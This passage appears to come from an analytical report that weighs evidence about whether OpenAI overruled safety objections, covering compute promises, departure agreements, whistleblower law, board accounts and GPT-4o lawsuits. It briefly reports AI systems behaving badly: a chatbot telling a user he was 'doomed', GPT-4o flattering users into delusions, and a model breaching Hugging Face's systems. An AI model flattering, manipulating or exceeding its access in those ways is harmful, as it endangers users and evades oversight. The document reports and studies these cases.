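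Mitchell's testimony suggests one reason former employees may complain about a company's culture instead of a specific overruled objection. Staff who are absent when executives decide cannot report that anyone refused their objection, only that nobody asked them. After this has happened several times, they may describe it as the company's culture. Such complaints could reflect many sidelined objections or a general disagreement about how fast to develop AI, and a statement like Brundage's is compatible with either.

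Testifying under oath does little to make such general statements more reliable. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that "prioritized deployment over rigor" was a lie, because it is a judgement about many decisions. The oath is a better reason to trust Saunders's specific claim about the faulty access controls.

### The promise of 20 per cent

Other sources give substantial support to Leike's complaint about compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In his posts of 17 May 2024, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do.

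Four days later, Kahn reported in Fortune that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. They said the team got a much smaller share through the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

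Leike and the six people who spoke to Fortune can't be counted as seven independent witnesses, because Leike may have been one of the six. The team had only about 25 members, so the others could have learned of the refusals in the same meetings, or from Leike, who ran the team. They could also have read his posts before they spoke to Fortune. Saunders told the Senate that the team's leaders had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed", but he had worked under Leike and left three months before him, so he probably knew Leike's reasons only from Leike.

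The report still adds details that are missing from the posts Fortune quoted. Its sources described the extra requests, named the executive who delivered the refusals and explained how the budget worked. Five supported Leike's account and said that the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Altman was briefly removed by the board and Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, lost his influence. One said that the shortage had existed from the start. People who had agreed on a story or were repeating Leike's would have been less likely to differ over this. It is therefore reasonable to accept that the team repeatedly asked for more computing power and that senior executives refused.

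It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the final year. At 5 per cent a year, OpenAI would have owed the team only about 4 per cent in the ten months before disbanding it, so the team could have been on schedule with far less than 20 per cent. But by disbanding the team, OpenAI ensured that it would never receive the rest.

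Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him, said that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work", and put more emphasis on testing models already in development than on theoretical work about future ones. Fortune's account of their reply does not include an answer about computing power. Their preference for practical testing could explain why they gave the team less computing power than it wanted, but not why OpenAI had announced the 20 per cent.

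Superalignment's members wanted processors for research and were not asking OpenAI to hold back a product, so the refusal was not an overruled safety objection. It does show that senior executives turned down requests from safety researchers. Murati is also named in the anonymous account of the GPT-4o tests. Kahn co-wrote that article too, so the same people may have been sources for both.

### What keeps leavers quiet, and what colours their accounts

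Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticise it. The company asked them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from speaking badly of it or revealing that the agreement existed. Kahn reported that OpenAI could take back vested equity (shares already earned) from anyone who broke the agreement. Employees also learned that they would forfeit this equity if they refused to sign. Saunders described the same terms to the Senate. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake.

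OpenAI backed down after Vox published the terms. Altman wrote that he had not known of the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said the company had never taken back anyone's equity, and he offered to correct the agreements of former employees who were worried about them.

Statements from before this change need careful reading, because departing employees who disagreed with the company had good reason to keep quiet. Neither praise nor silence is good evidence of what they thought. When Sutskever left in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and he may well have believed it. Leike publicly criticised the company before it withdrew the terms and may have thought he was risking his shares, so his sincerity is easier to accept.

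The change left confidentiality agreements in place, so former employees could share their opinions but still could not disclose confidential facts. The signatories of the June 2024 open letter, which Saunders attached to his testimony, asked for protection when they publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Without such protection, a former employee can safely say that a company neglects safety, but probably cannot say who objected to a model in a particular meeting and what the chief executive replied. This may be the main reason named accounts are so general.

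The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accusing OpenAI of using agreements that illegally discouraged staff from taking concerns to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The complaint concerned the freedom to report problems, so even a ruling against OpenAI would not show that anyone had overruled a safety objection.

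Money can also influence people who do speak. Former employees who still own OpenAI shares may soften their criticism because it could lower the shares' value. A new job can have the opposite effect and make criticism harsher. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor that presents itself as more careful about safety, although he published his criticism before he announced the move. Google fired Mitchell in 2021, citing breaches of its conduct and security rules, and OpenAI fired Beiermeister. Both have inside knowledge of their former employers, but also reason to judge them harshly. Their descriptions of events are therefore more useful than their views of anyone's motives.

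### Twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Such a brief lets outsiders offer a court information or arguments. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that most of the twelve had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy. They included Adler, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Rosie Campbell, who later gave evidence in court.

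One signatory, the researcher Todor Markov, added his own declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew about the non-disparagement agreements. He also said OpenAI had used its charter, a public statement of its principles, as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. Markov told Goldman that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, because a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI shares.

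Markov's claim deserves some of the extra credibility given to what lawyers call a statement against interest, one that could seriously harm the person making it. But he had also joined Anthropic, which could benefit if OpenAI suffered, and OpenAI pointed out in its reply to the brief that some of the signatories now worked there. His savings probably mattered more to him than any advantage to Anthropic, so on balance he had more to lose than to gain.

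This makes it likely that Markov meant what he said, but it does not make him better informed. He could report firsthand what Altman told employees, but to know that Altman was lying, he would also need to know what Altman knew at the time. Altman has said publicly that he was unaware of the equity provision. Markov's claim about the charter likewise depends on what the leaders intended. The other eleven signatories may not have faced the same financial risk, since they may have owned fewer shares or none.

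The brief, a single document signed by twelve former employees, concerned OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Several of the signers also appear elsewhere. Kokotajlo and Saunders, for example, had signed the open letter of June 2024, so adding up the signatures on both documents counts them twice. OpenAI answered that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same, but did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. For a dispute about a launch, the brief is useful mainly as background on how much these employees trusted the leadership.

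### How far whistleblower law now reaches

When Leike and Kokotajlo left, US law offered them little protection. Most rules for private companies protected employees who reported illegal conduct, and launching a model that employees consider unsafe is often legal. California partly changed this with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees who warn of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The text published by FindLaw protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but does not list journalists. An employee who sues must show that the warning probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing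 evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the warning. That rule helps because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company fired a critic for criticising it.

The protection is narrow. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from early 2026, notes that employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law are protected only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many people this includes. Contractors, who often test models for AI companies, are not covered. The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, acted without human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. The state can fine a company at most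 $10,000 for each act of retaliation, although an employee who sues can also win damages.

In the GPT-4o dispute, employees who thought the tests had been rushed but expected the model to pass could hardly have claimed a catastrophic danger. They might now have another basis for reporting under SB 53, because a large developer must follow its own published safety framework. If it skipped a test that the framework required, any employee could report the violation to the authorities. A warning that erotic chats would make users emotionally dependent would probably not qualify, unless the feature also broke another law.

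The law may also create records of which company leaders learned of a warning and when. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for these reports, update the employee every month, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive named in a complaint does not receive it this way. The records could become evidence if a dispute reaches court, but the public may otherwise see little of them, since the law sends disclosures to managers and officials.

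Federal protection was still only a proposal as of August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no 50-casualty threshold. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Three broader bills on advanced AI were still awaiting action on 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

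Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the remaining gap with the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body. The federal bill would protect the employee if they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific, even if they did not identify a law that OpenAI was breaking.

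## Statements by board members

As directors of OpenAI, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley could demand documents from Sam Altman and vote to dismiss him, powers that employees lacked. They voted to dismiss him on 17 November 2023, but he returned within a week and they left the board. Both have since spoken publicly about what the board knew of the company's safety reviews. Their statements are good evidence of what Altman told the board, but weaker evidence of what happened at the launches.

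### What a director can know

Directors learn about a company mainly from management's board papers, from executives, and from employees who approach them in confidence. To show that a CEO was wrong to call a review complete, a director needs the review's records or an account from someone who took part in it.

When the board dismissed Altman, its other members were Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, according to a law-journal article by Fan and Nguyen. Brockman and Sutskever helped Altman run the company, while the other three worked elsewhere. Toner said in a podcast interview, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (The TED AI Show, 2024), that the CEO was the board's main source of information about the company. A safety specialist on the board might have asked harder questions. However, Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked the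 candidates other directors wanted, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

In October 2023 the directors also heard from two executives. Toner told The TED AI Show that the two said they could not trust Altman, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots to support this. She said they had since tried to play it down. They were probably Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* names among the employees who complained. TechCrunch describes the complaints more mildly, as about a "conflict-averse management style". Both executives later signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Toner can testify that they complained, but she knows how Altman treated them only from their accounts and the screenshots.

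### Toner's account of the board and Altman

Toner said little for six months after the dismissal, partly on advice to keep quiet during an investigation. In the interview, published on 28 May 2024, she said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Two of her examples concern launches or the reviews that precede them.

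Toner's better-known example is that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She presumably meant the outside directors, since Brockman and Sutskever were senior figures at the company that built it. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody thought the launch worth announcing to the board, but it doesn't contradict Toner. Her example shows that the outside directors had no chance to act as a check, but it doesn't involve an overruled objection, because they couldn't object to a launch they hadn't heard about.

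Her other example is more relevant but much vaguer. She said Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible to know how well they worked. She gave no date or product, and said she could not share all her examples. The inaccuracies she described could also have been honest mistakes. She more directly accused Altman of lying in an alleged attempt to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked. She conceded that he could always offer an innocent explanation for a single incident, but said the directors had lost trust because there were so many.

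OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment (*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Hetzner noted that readers could attribute Toner's remarks to resentment, and Toner does have an interest in defending the failed decision to fire Altman. She also said, without having witnessed it, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to lead, had fired him. Paul Graham, its cofounder, disputed this and said that Altman had agreed to leave when asked to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Toner's account of her own dealings with Altman therefore deserves more weight than her account of his earlier career.

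In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, published in The Economist two days before the interview appeared, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Business Insider reported that they stood by Altman's dismissal and cited what senior leaders had told the board. TIME (2024) quoted their warning that, without external oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable". The article is mainly a case for regulation, but it is useful as evidence because McCauley put her name to the complaint about Altman. However, she and Toner sat in the same meetings and discussed his conduct for weeks, so their recollections are only partly independent. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit later heard from both women. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley's testimony was a recorded deposition.

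### Three features of GPT-4

Hagey's book excerpt gives a specific case of what Toner had described only in general terms. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* reports that the excerpt draws on dozens of interviews with insiders. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the DSB, the joint safety board with Microsoft, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the DSB had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of the excerpt. TBPN Digest adds that she found out by asking for the documentation.

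This claim is stronger than most in the dispute because anyone with the DSB's records could check whether they contain three approvals from before the meeting. Several directors would also have heard what Altman said. Even so, the story may come from a single source. Toner made the request, so Hagey probably learned the result from her or someone she had told. The incident may also be one of the "multiple occasions" in the podcast, in which case the interview and the book describe the same event.

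A letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024) quotes an OpenAI statement that the DSB would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". This wording suggests that OpenAI needed the DSB's approval to launch such a model, although Warren's office also asked OpenAI what the threshold was and how the board reached its decisions.

But the lack of approval doesn't mean that the DSB refused the other two features. It may not have considered them yet, and it still had time to do so before GPT-4's general release in March 2023. Neither summary of Hagey's excerpt reports that OpenAI launched the features without approval or that anyone on the DSB objected to them. Altman may have lied, misunderstood a colleague or treated an expected approval as already given. We would need to know what his staff had told him before the meeting to tell which. If Hagey's account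 is right, the incident does show that the directors could not rely on Altman's word about whether a safety review had taken place. A similar dispute about GPT-4 Turbo came up in Musk's lawsuit.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

The Indian test became public long before anyone asked whether it had been approved. On 23 November 2022, a user called Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". The post attracted attention the following February, after Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot, which gave some users similarly disturbing replies. According to Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out the apparent test in India. Fortune (2023) could not verify Gupta's exchange but reported that Microsoft had confirmed Sydney was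 a precursor to the new Bing.

These reports raised the possibility that Microsoft had received a warning and launched anyway. In a blog post quoted by Semafor, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that the company thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing it. Gupta posted his complaint on a support forum, and the people who decided on the launch may not have seen it. He was also a member of the public, so his post was not an internal safety objection.

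Daniel Kokotajlo raised the question of safety approval in June 2024, in a second-hand account in the New York Times. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the newspaper that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later reversed this statement. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam places the reversal after a New Yorker investigation in 2026. That date must be wrong, because an August 2024 letter from Senator Warren's office had already described the reversal as an admission that Microsoft had used an early version of GPT-4 in India "prior to safety approval".

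Microsoft's admission is the best evidence in the case. The company ran the test and could check its own records, and admitting it meant withdrawing a denial that had suited it better. The episode also shows that a spokesperson's flat denial does not settle such a question. The Warren letter helps date the reversal, but it takes its account of the test from the New York Times, so it is not independent evidence of what happened.

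Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman and Brockman had said nothing about the breach during a six-hour board meeting, and that an independent director heard of it afterwards in the hallway, according to TBPN Digest. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz covered the incident again in the New Yorker in April 2026. Their article drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. Madhyamam's retelling identifies the director as McCauley. Both accounts of the hallway conversation probably come from her or the person who told her, so the second article adds little corroboration on this point. Other people at the meeting could confirm or deny that Altman and Brockman did not mention the breach.

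It is less certain that Altman was hiding anything. Madhyamam also writes that OpenAI's leaders did not learn of the test at the time. If Altman was unaware of it when the board met, he had nothing to disclose. Yet the same article says OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, so somebody at the company must have known beforehand. Whoever spoke to McCauley also knew by the end of the meeting. An email or message telling Altman about the test before the meeting would show that he knew, but none of these accounts mentions one.

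If OpenAI staff advised Microsoft to wait because of a risk, and Microsoft's managers knew this and went ahead, they overruled a safety objection. However, only Madhyamam's retelling mentions this advice, and it does not give the reason for it. Without the advice, the test skipped a review in which the DSB might have objected, but no known objection was overruled. In both versions Microsoft ran the test, and the complaint against Altman is about what he failed to tell his board.

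Jacob Hilton, a researcher who worked at OpenAI at the time, told the New Yorker that the matter had been "kind of completely ignored". Rosie Campbell, who had joined the company in 2021, testified about it in May 2026 as a witness for Musk. She said that Microsoft had deployed the model before the DSB evaluated it. According to TechCrunch, she also said that the model was not a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for when the technology became more powerful.

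Campbell's concession is credible because it weakened the case of the side that had called her. It also fits what OpenAI was doing with GPT-4 at the time. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz, whose company was an early customer, recalls receiving access by email in August 2022 with encouragement to explore new uses. Outsiders were already using the model three months before Gupta's post, although Labenz knew he was trying a preview. Campbell worried that a company that skips a review when little is at stake may do so again when the danger is greater.

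| Source | What it added | How the source knew | Independent of the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta, November 2022 | A Microsoft chatbot was giving hostile replies in India | Used it | Yes |
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | The test lacked the DSB's approval | Colleagues told him | Unclear |
| Microsoft, by August 2024 | The model was an early GPT-4, and the test came before approval | Ran the test | Yes |
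| Warren letter, August 2024 | A latest possible date for Microsoft's reversal | Press reports | No |
| Hagey, 2025 | Altman and Brockman did not tell the board | Interviews with insiders | Probably relies on directors |
| Farrow and Marantz, April 2026 | McCauley's name and Hilton's remark | Interviews and documents | Partly |
| Campbell, May 2026 | The risk was small, but the precedent mattered | Worked at OpenAI; source of her knowledge not reported | Possibly |

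Microsoft's admission and Campbell's testimony agree with Kokotajlo's account, so readers can accept that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Indian users before the DSB had approved it. The claim that Altman knowingly kept this from OpenAI's board is plausible but relies on far fewer people's accounts.

### Whether the board dismissed Altman over safety

The board never said that it dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous launch, though some people have taken the dismissal as proof that it did. In its announcement on 17 November 2023, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work. Three days later Emmett Shear, the newly appointed interim CEO, wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that he had checked the reasoning before he took the job (Shear, 2023). In December, Toner also told the Wall Street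 Journal that the dismissal was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The new board then commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI said that Altman's dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but too hastily and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

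Taylor and Summers relied on this review when they rejected Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They said that WilmerHale had ruled out safety concerns as a reason for replacing Altman, and they described him as "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) also covered their reply. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus objected that Taylor and Summers were refuting something the old board had never said. Marcus was openly taking Toner's side, but the wording of the November announcement supports him on this point.

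The reply and the directors' accounts mostly address different questions. WilmerHale's finding explains why the directors voted as they did, while Toner claims that Altman gave them wrong information about safety reviews. Both can be true, because directors who discover that a CEO has misreported an approval may dismiss him as unreliable even if they think the product is safe. The test in India, which TechCrunch calls one of the red flags that led to the dismissal, fits this explanation. It would contradict WilmerHale's finding if the board had feared the model itself, but not if the directors' complaint was that nobody had told them about the test.

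WilmerHale also concluded that the November announcement accurately described the board's reasons. The firm therefore accepted that the directors really doubted Altman's candour, but this does not establish whether they were right to doubt it. Its finding that his conduct did not require removal does not clear him of misleading them, since a board can decide that a CEO has misled it and still keep him. Taylor and Summers's own experience of Altman is weak evidence about the disputed events, which took place in 2022, before they joined the board.

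Shear asked the old board for its reasons before WilmerHale started work, so his statement is separate from the firm's findings, though the directors were a source for both. He had been in the job for only a few hours and could not have investigated much himself. His phrase "specific disagreement" does not rule out a general loss of trust in how Altman reported on safety. The WilmerHale summary and the Economist reply count as one rebuttal, because Taylor and Summers, who wrote the reply, chaired the committee that oversaw the review and quote its findings.

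Shear had promised an investigation that would "generate a full report", but OpenAI published only the summary (OODA Loop, 2024). WilmerHale was better placed than any journalist to compare Altman's statements to the board with the DSB's records, but the summary does not mention the DSB, the three features or the test in India. The firm may have examined these incidents and found nothing wrong, confirmed them and thought them too minor to require dismissal, or never looked into them.

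## Complaints in the GPT-4o lawsuits

A lawsuit can force OpenAI to hand over records that a published summary leaves out, but it begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff makes allegations before anyone has tested the evidence. Since August 2025, bereaved families, users and state governments have filed dozens of complaints against OpenAI, many of them about GPT-4o. Some contain the most direct accusation in the dispute, that safety staff asked for more time to test the model and Sam Altman "personally overruled them". Other court filings and news reports have repeated the sentence, but the lawyers who first used it cited no source.

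### What a complaint is for

A complaint sets out what the plaintiff alleges and why the law should provide a remedy. In California, the defendant can respond with a demurrer, which argues that the plaintiff would lose even if every alleged fact were true. When ruling on a demurrer, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true, but not the conclusions the plaintiff's lawyers draw from them. A judge who rejects a demurrer has therefore made no finding about what Altman did.

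Lawyers take little legal risk when they accuse someone in a complaint. California's litigation privilege protects them from defamation suits over what they write in court filings, and a related rule protects newspapers that report the filings fairly and accurately. The one real check is that a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or that claims specifically marked as needing further investigation will probably have evidence after it. A court can punish a lawyer who had no basis for a claim, but at this stage a newspaper article may be enough.

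Plaintiffs allege something "on information and belief" when they believe it but do not know it first-hand. Matthew and Maria Raine, who brought the first of the major GPT-4o suits, allege their own acts and experiences from personal knowledge and everything else on information and belief. They can testify about their son, but they never worked at OpenAI, so everything they allege about how the company launched the model is on information and belief. Readers can't tell from the phrase whether a claim came from a confidential witness or a newspaper.

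The word "personally" also has a legal use. A chief executive isn't liable for a company's wrongs just because of the job, so plaintiffs who want to sue Altman as an individual need to allege that he took part in those wrongs. The same allegation helps them seek punitive damages, which require proof of especially bad conduct. The Raines' lawyers therefore had good reason to accuse Altman, but they may never have to prove the accusation. The Raines could win their claim that GPT-4o was defectively designed without proving that anyone at OpenAI objected to the launch, because that claim depends on the product and not on what its makers knew.

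### Tracing the Raine complaint to its sources

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about his wish to die. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August and amended their complaint in October. Paragraphs 93 to 102 of the *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, describe how OpenAI came to launch GPT-4o. These paragraphs have no footnotes, but many of their claims match earlier press reports, especially the Washington Post's July 2024 article on the hurried tests of GPT-4o, which the Sun Journal reprinted.

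| Paragraph | Allegation | Closest earlier source | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | Altman released ChatGPT Enterprise in November 2023 despite safety team warnings | None given | OpenAI released it in August 2023 |
| 94 | Helen Toner said Altman had lied to the board about "critical safety risks" | Toner's 2024 interview | The words about safety risks are the lawyers' own |
| 95 | Every director who fired Altman had to leave | None given | Adam D'Angelo stayed |
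| 96 | Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google | Kahn and colleagues, on the motive | OpenAI denies the motive |
| 97 | OpenAI squeezed months of planned tests into one week, "according to reports" | Sun Journal | The article supports the week but not the months |
| 98 | Staff demanded more time and Altman personally overruled them | None given; Kahn and colleagues come closest | Their source named Mira Murati |
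| 98 | An employee said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing the model was safe | Sun Journal | The article does not identify the speaker as an employee |
| 99 | The preparedness team admitted that the tests were "squeezed" | Sun Journal | One representative said this, and added that the week was sufficient |
| 100 | The launch caused Ilya Sutskever to resign | Sun Journal, on the date | He had been absent since November 2023 |
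| 101 | Jan Leike revealed that OpenAI had broken its 20 per cent promise | Leike's posts and Kahn | The words the lawyers quote do not mention the promise |
| 102 | William Saunders saw a pattern of rushed safety work | Sun Journal, citing a podcast | He left three months before the launch |

Much of the passage is supported. An OpenAI representative confirmed the single week, and Leike did write that safety had taken a back seat to products. The sentence about Altman goes further than the Post, which reported complaints from employees but not that Altman had rejected them. The anonymous source quoted by Kahn and colleagues did describe a refusal, but attributed it to Murati. If the lawyers relied on this account, they replaced Murati with Altman.

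They may instead have a witness of their own, or have assumed that a chief executive must have approved the schedule. In the same complaint, the Raines are also suing up to ten unnamed OpenAI employees, some of whom allegedly "overrode recommendations to delay launch for safety reasons". Edelson PC writes that it does not yet know who they are. Someone who had watched Altman refuse the request could probably have named a few of them, which makes a well-placed witness less likely.

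It is also unclear what the staff had asked for. According to Edelson PC, they wanted more time for red teaming, which means searching for ways a model could be misused or cause harm. But red teaming of GPT-4o went on for months and was separate from the Preparedness tests that OpenAI fitted into one week. Staff may have asked for more red teaming before the launch, but the reports about that week do not show that they did.

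This difference matters most when the lawyers connect the schedule to Adam's death, in a part of the complaint called "The Seven-Day Safety Review That Failed Adam". The hurried tests concerned catastrophic risks. The closest category in OpenAI's framework at the time, persuasion, did not cover how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager, so more time for the same tests would probably not have protected Adam. The lawyers mention that the preparedness team studies catastrophic risks, but they still present the lack of time for its tests as the reason OpenAI missed the danger to him.

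The lawyers also changed the meaning of a sentence from the Post by leaving out its opening, where the reporters wrote that employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. The lawyers wrote that employees had reported being "dismayed" to see their "vaunted new preparedness protocol" treated as an afterthought. The quoted words are the reporters' summary of what employees felt.

Some of the dates in the complaints are wrong or misleading. ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for businesses, came out on 28 August 2023, more than two months before the date in the complaint. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and the lawyers may have confused the two products. If so, their claim is a confused account of the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped review by the Deployment Safety Board. As written, the claim does not identify a real launch, so it cannot be checked against a record of warnings.

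The complaint's statement that Saunders spoke "after the rushed launch" is accurate but easy to misread, because he was describing work he had seen before he left OpenAI. Sutskever's resignation is also weak evidence about GPT-4o. OpenAI announced it the day after the launch, but he had stayed away from the company since Altman's return the previous November.

### How one passage spread

On 6 November 2025 two American legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, filed seven more suits in California. Tech Justice Law lists the plaintiffs as Shamblin, Irwin, Fox, Enneking, Madden, Brooks and Lacey. Some had lost a relative to suicide, while others said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* reported that the filings repeated a sentence saying the tragedy was not a glitch or "an unforeseen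 edge case". The Raines' lawyers, from a different firm, had already used almost the same sentence.

The copying goes much further in the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT persuaded him over three weeks in May 2025 that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery, until he asked Google's chatbot Gemini, which told him this was almost certainly untrue. His lawyers' account of the GPT-4o launch follows the Raine passage nearly word for word, including the sentence about Altman and the wrong date for ChatGPT Enterprise.

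Other errors suggest that some of the text was written for someone else. Brooks's complaint refers to a "fatal injury", though he is alive, and to the loss of "her job and apartment". It also shares an ungrammatical phrase about the defendants' "direct and tangible roles" with the Irwin complaint, by Tech Justice Law (2025). These errors don't count against Brooks's own account, for which he has chat logs. But because two plaintiffs' lawyers repeat the same sentence about Altman, and the same mistake about a product launch a few lines earlier, the second complaint is not evidence that anyone checked the first.

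In a press release about the seven suits, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) more specifically accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o "despite internal warnings that the product was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". A sycophantic chatbot flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Fortune (2025) repeated the claim almost word for word and attributed it to the lawsuits.

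If such warnings existed, they would fill the largest gap in the evidence about GPT-4o. They would show that staff foresaw the kind of harm the plaintiffs say they suffered, whereas the employees who complained about the schedule expected the model to pass its tests. But the Brooks complaint describes no warning before the launch that GPT-4o flattered or manipulated people. Brooks's lawyers write that Altman pushed GPT-4o to market "over safety team objections", and later refer to "safety team warnings". Each time they point back to earlier paragraphs, which contain the demand for more testing time, the comments by Leike and Saunders, and the misdated claim about ChatGPT Enterprise.

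The lawyers describe a later episode, in April 2025, when OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic" and said it had withdrawn the update. A warning about that version might be relevant to Brooks, whose delusion began the following month, but it could not have been an objection to the May 2024 launch.

In 2026 the same two groups filed further suits and changed the passage again. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines, a Californian who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, gives almost the same account of the launch as its *Complaint* for the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. The lawyers dropped Saunders and the claim about ChatGPT Enterprise, two of the weakest points, and added footnotes. The sentence about Altman still has no source of its own, and the claim about the single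 week no longer includes the words "according to reports".

Several of the additions make the account less accurate. Both complaints quote a person they describe as involved in testing GPT-4o, who called the shorter testing time "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". The quotation comes from the Financial Times article of April 2025. According to Outsource Accelerator's summary of that article, this person was testing o3, which OpenAI released almost a year after GPT-4o. The lawyers also list among the consequences of GPT-4o the claim that Altman had "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing launches, but the Bloomberg article they cite for it is from November 2023, before GPT-4o's release.

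The most serious change is to the order of events. Tech Justice Law opens the Lines account with a warning from OpenAI's "top safety researchers" that safety had taken a back seat to shiny products. Altman replies that the company is committed to doing more. The lawyers then write that he "instead" overruled his safety team and rushed GPT-4o to market. But Leike wrote the criticism on 17 May 2024, four days after the launch, and Altman was replying to him. Altman could not have read it before he made the decision, although the lawyers present it as a warning he received and ignored.

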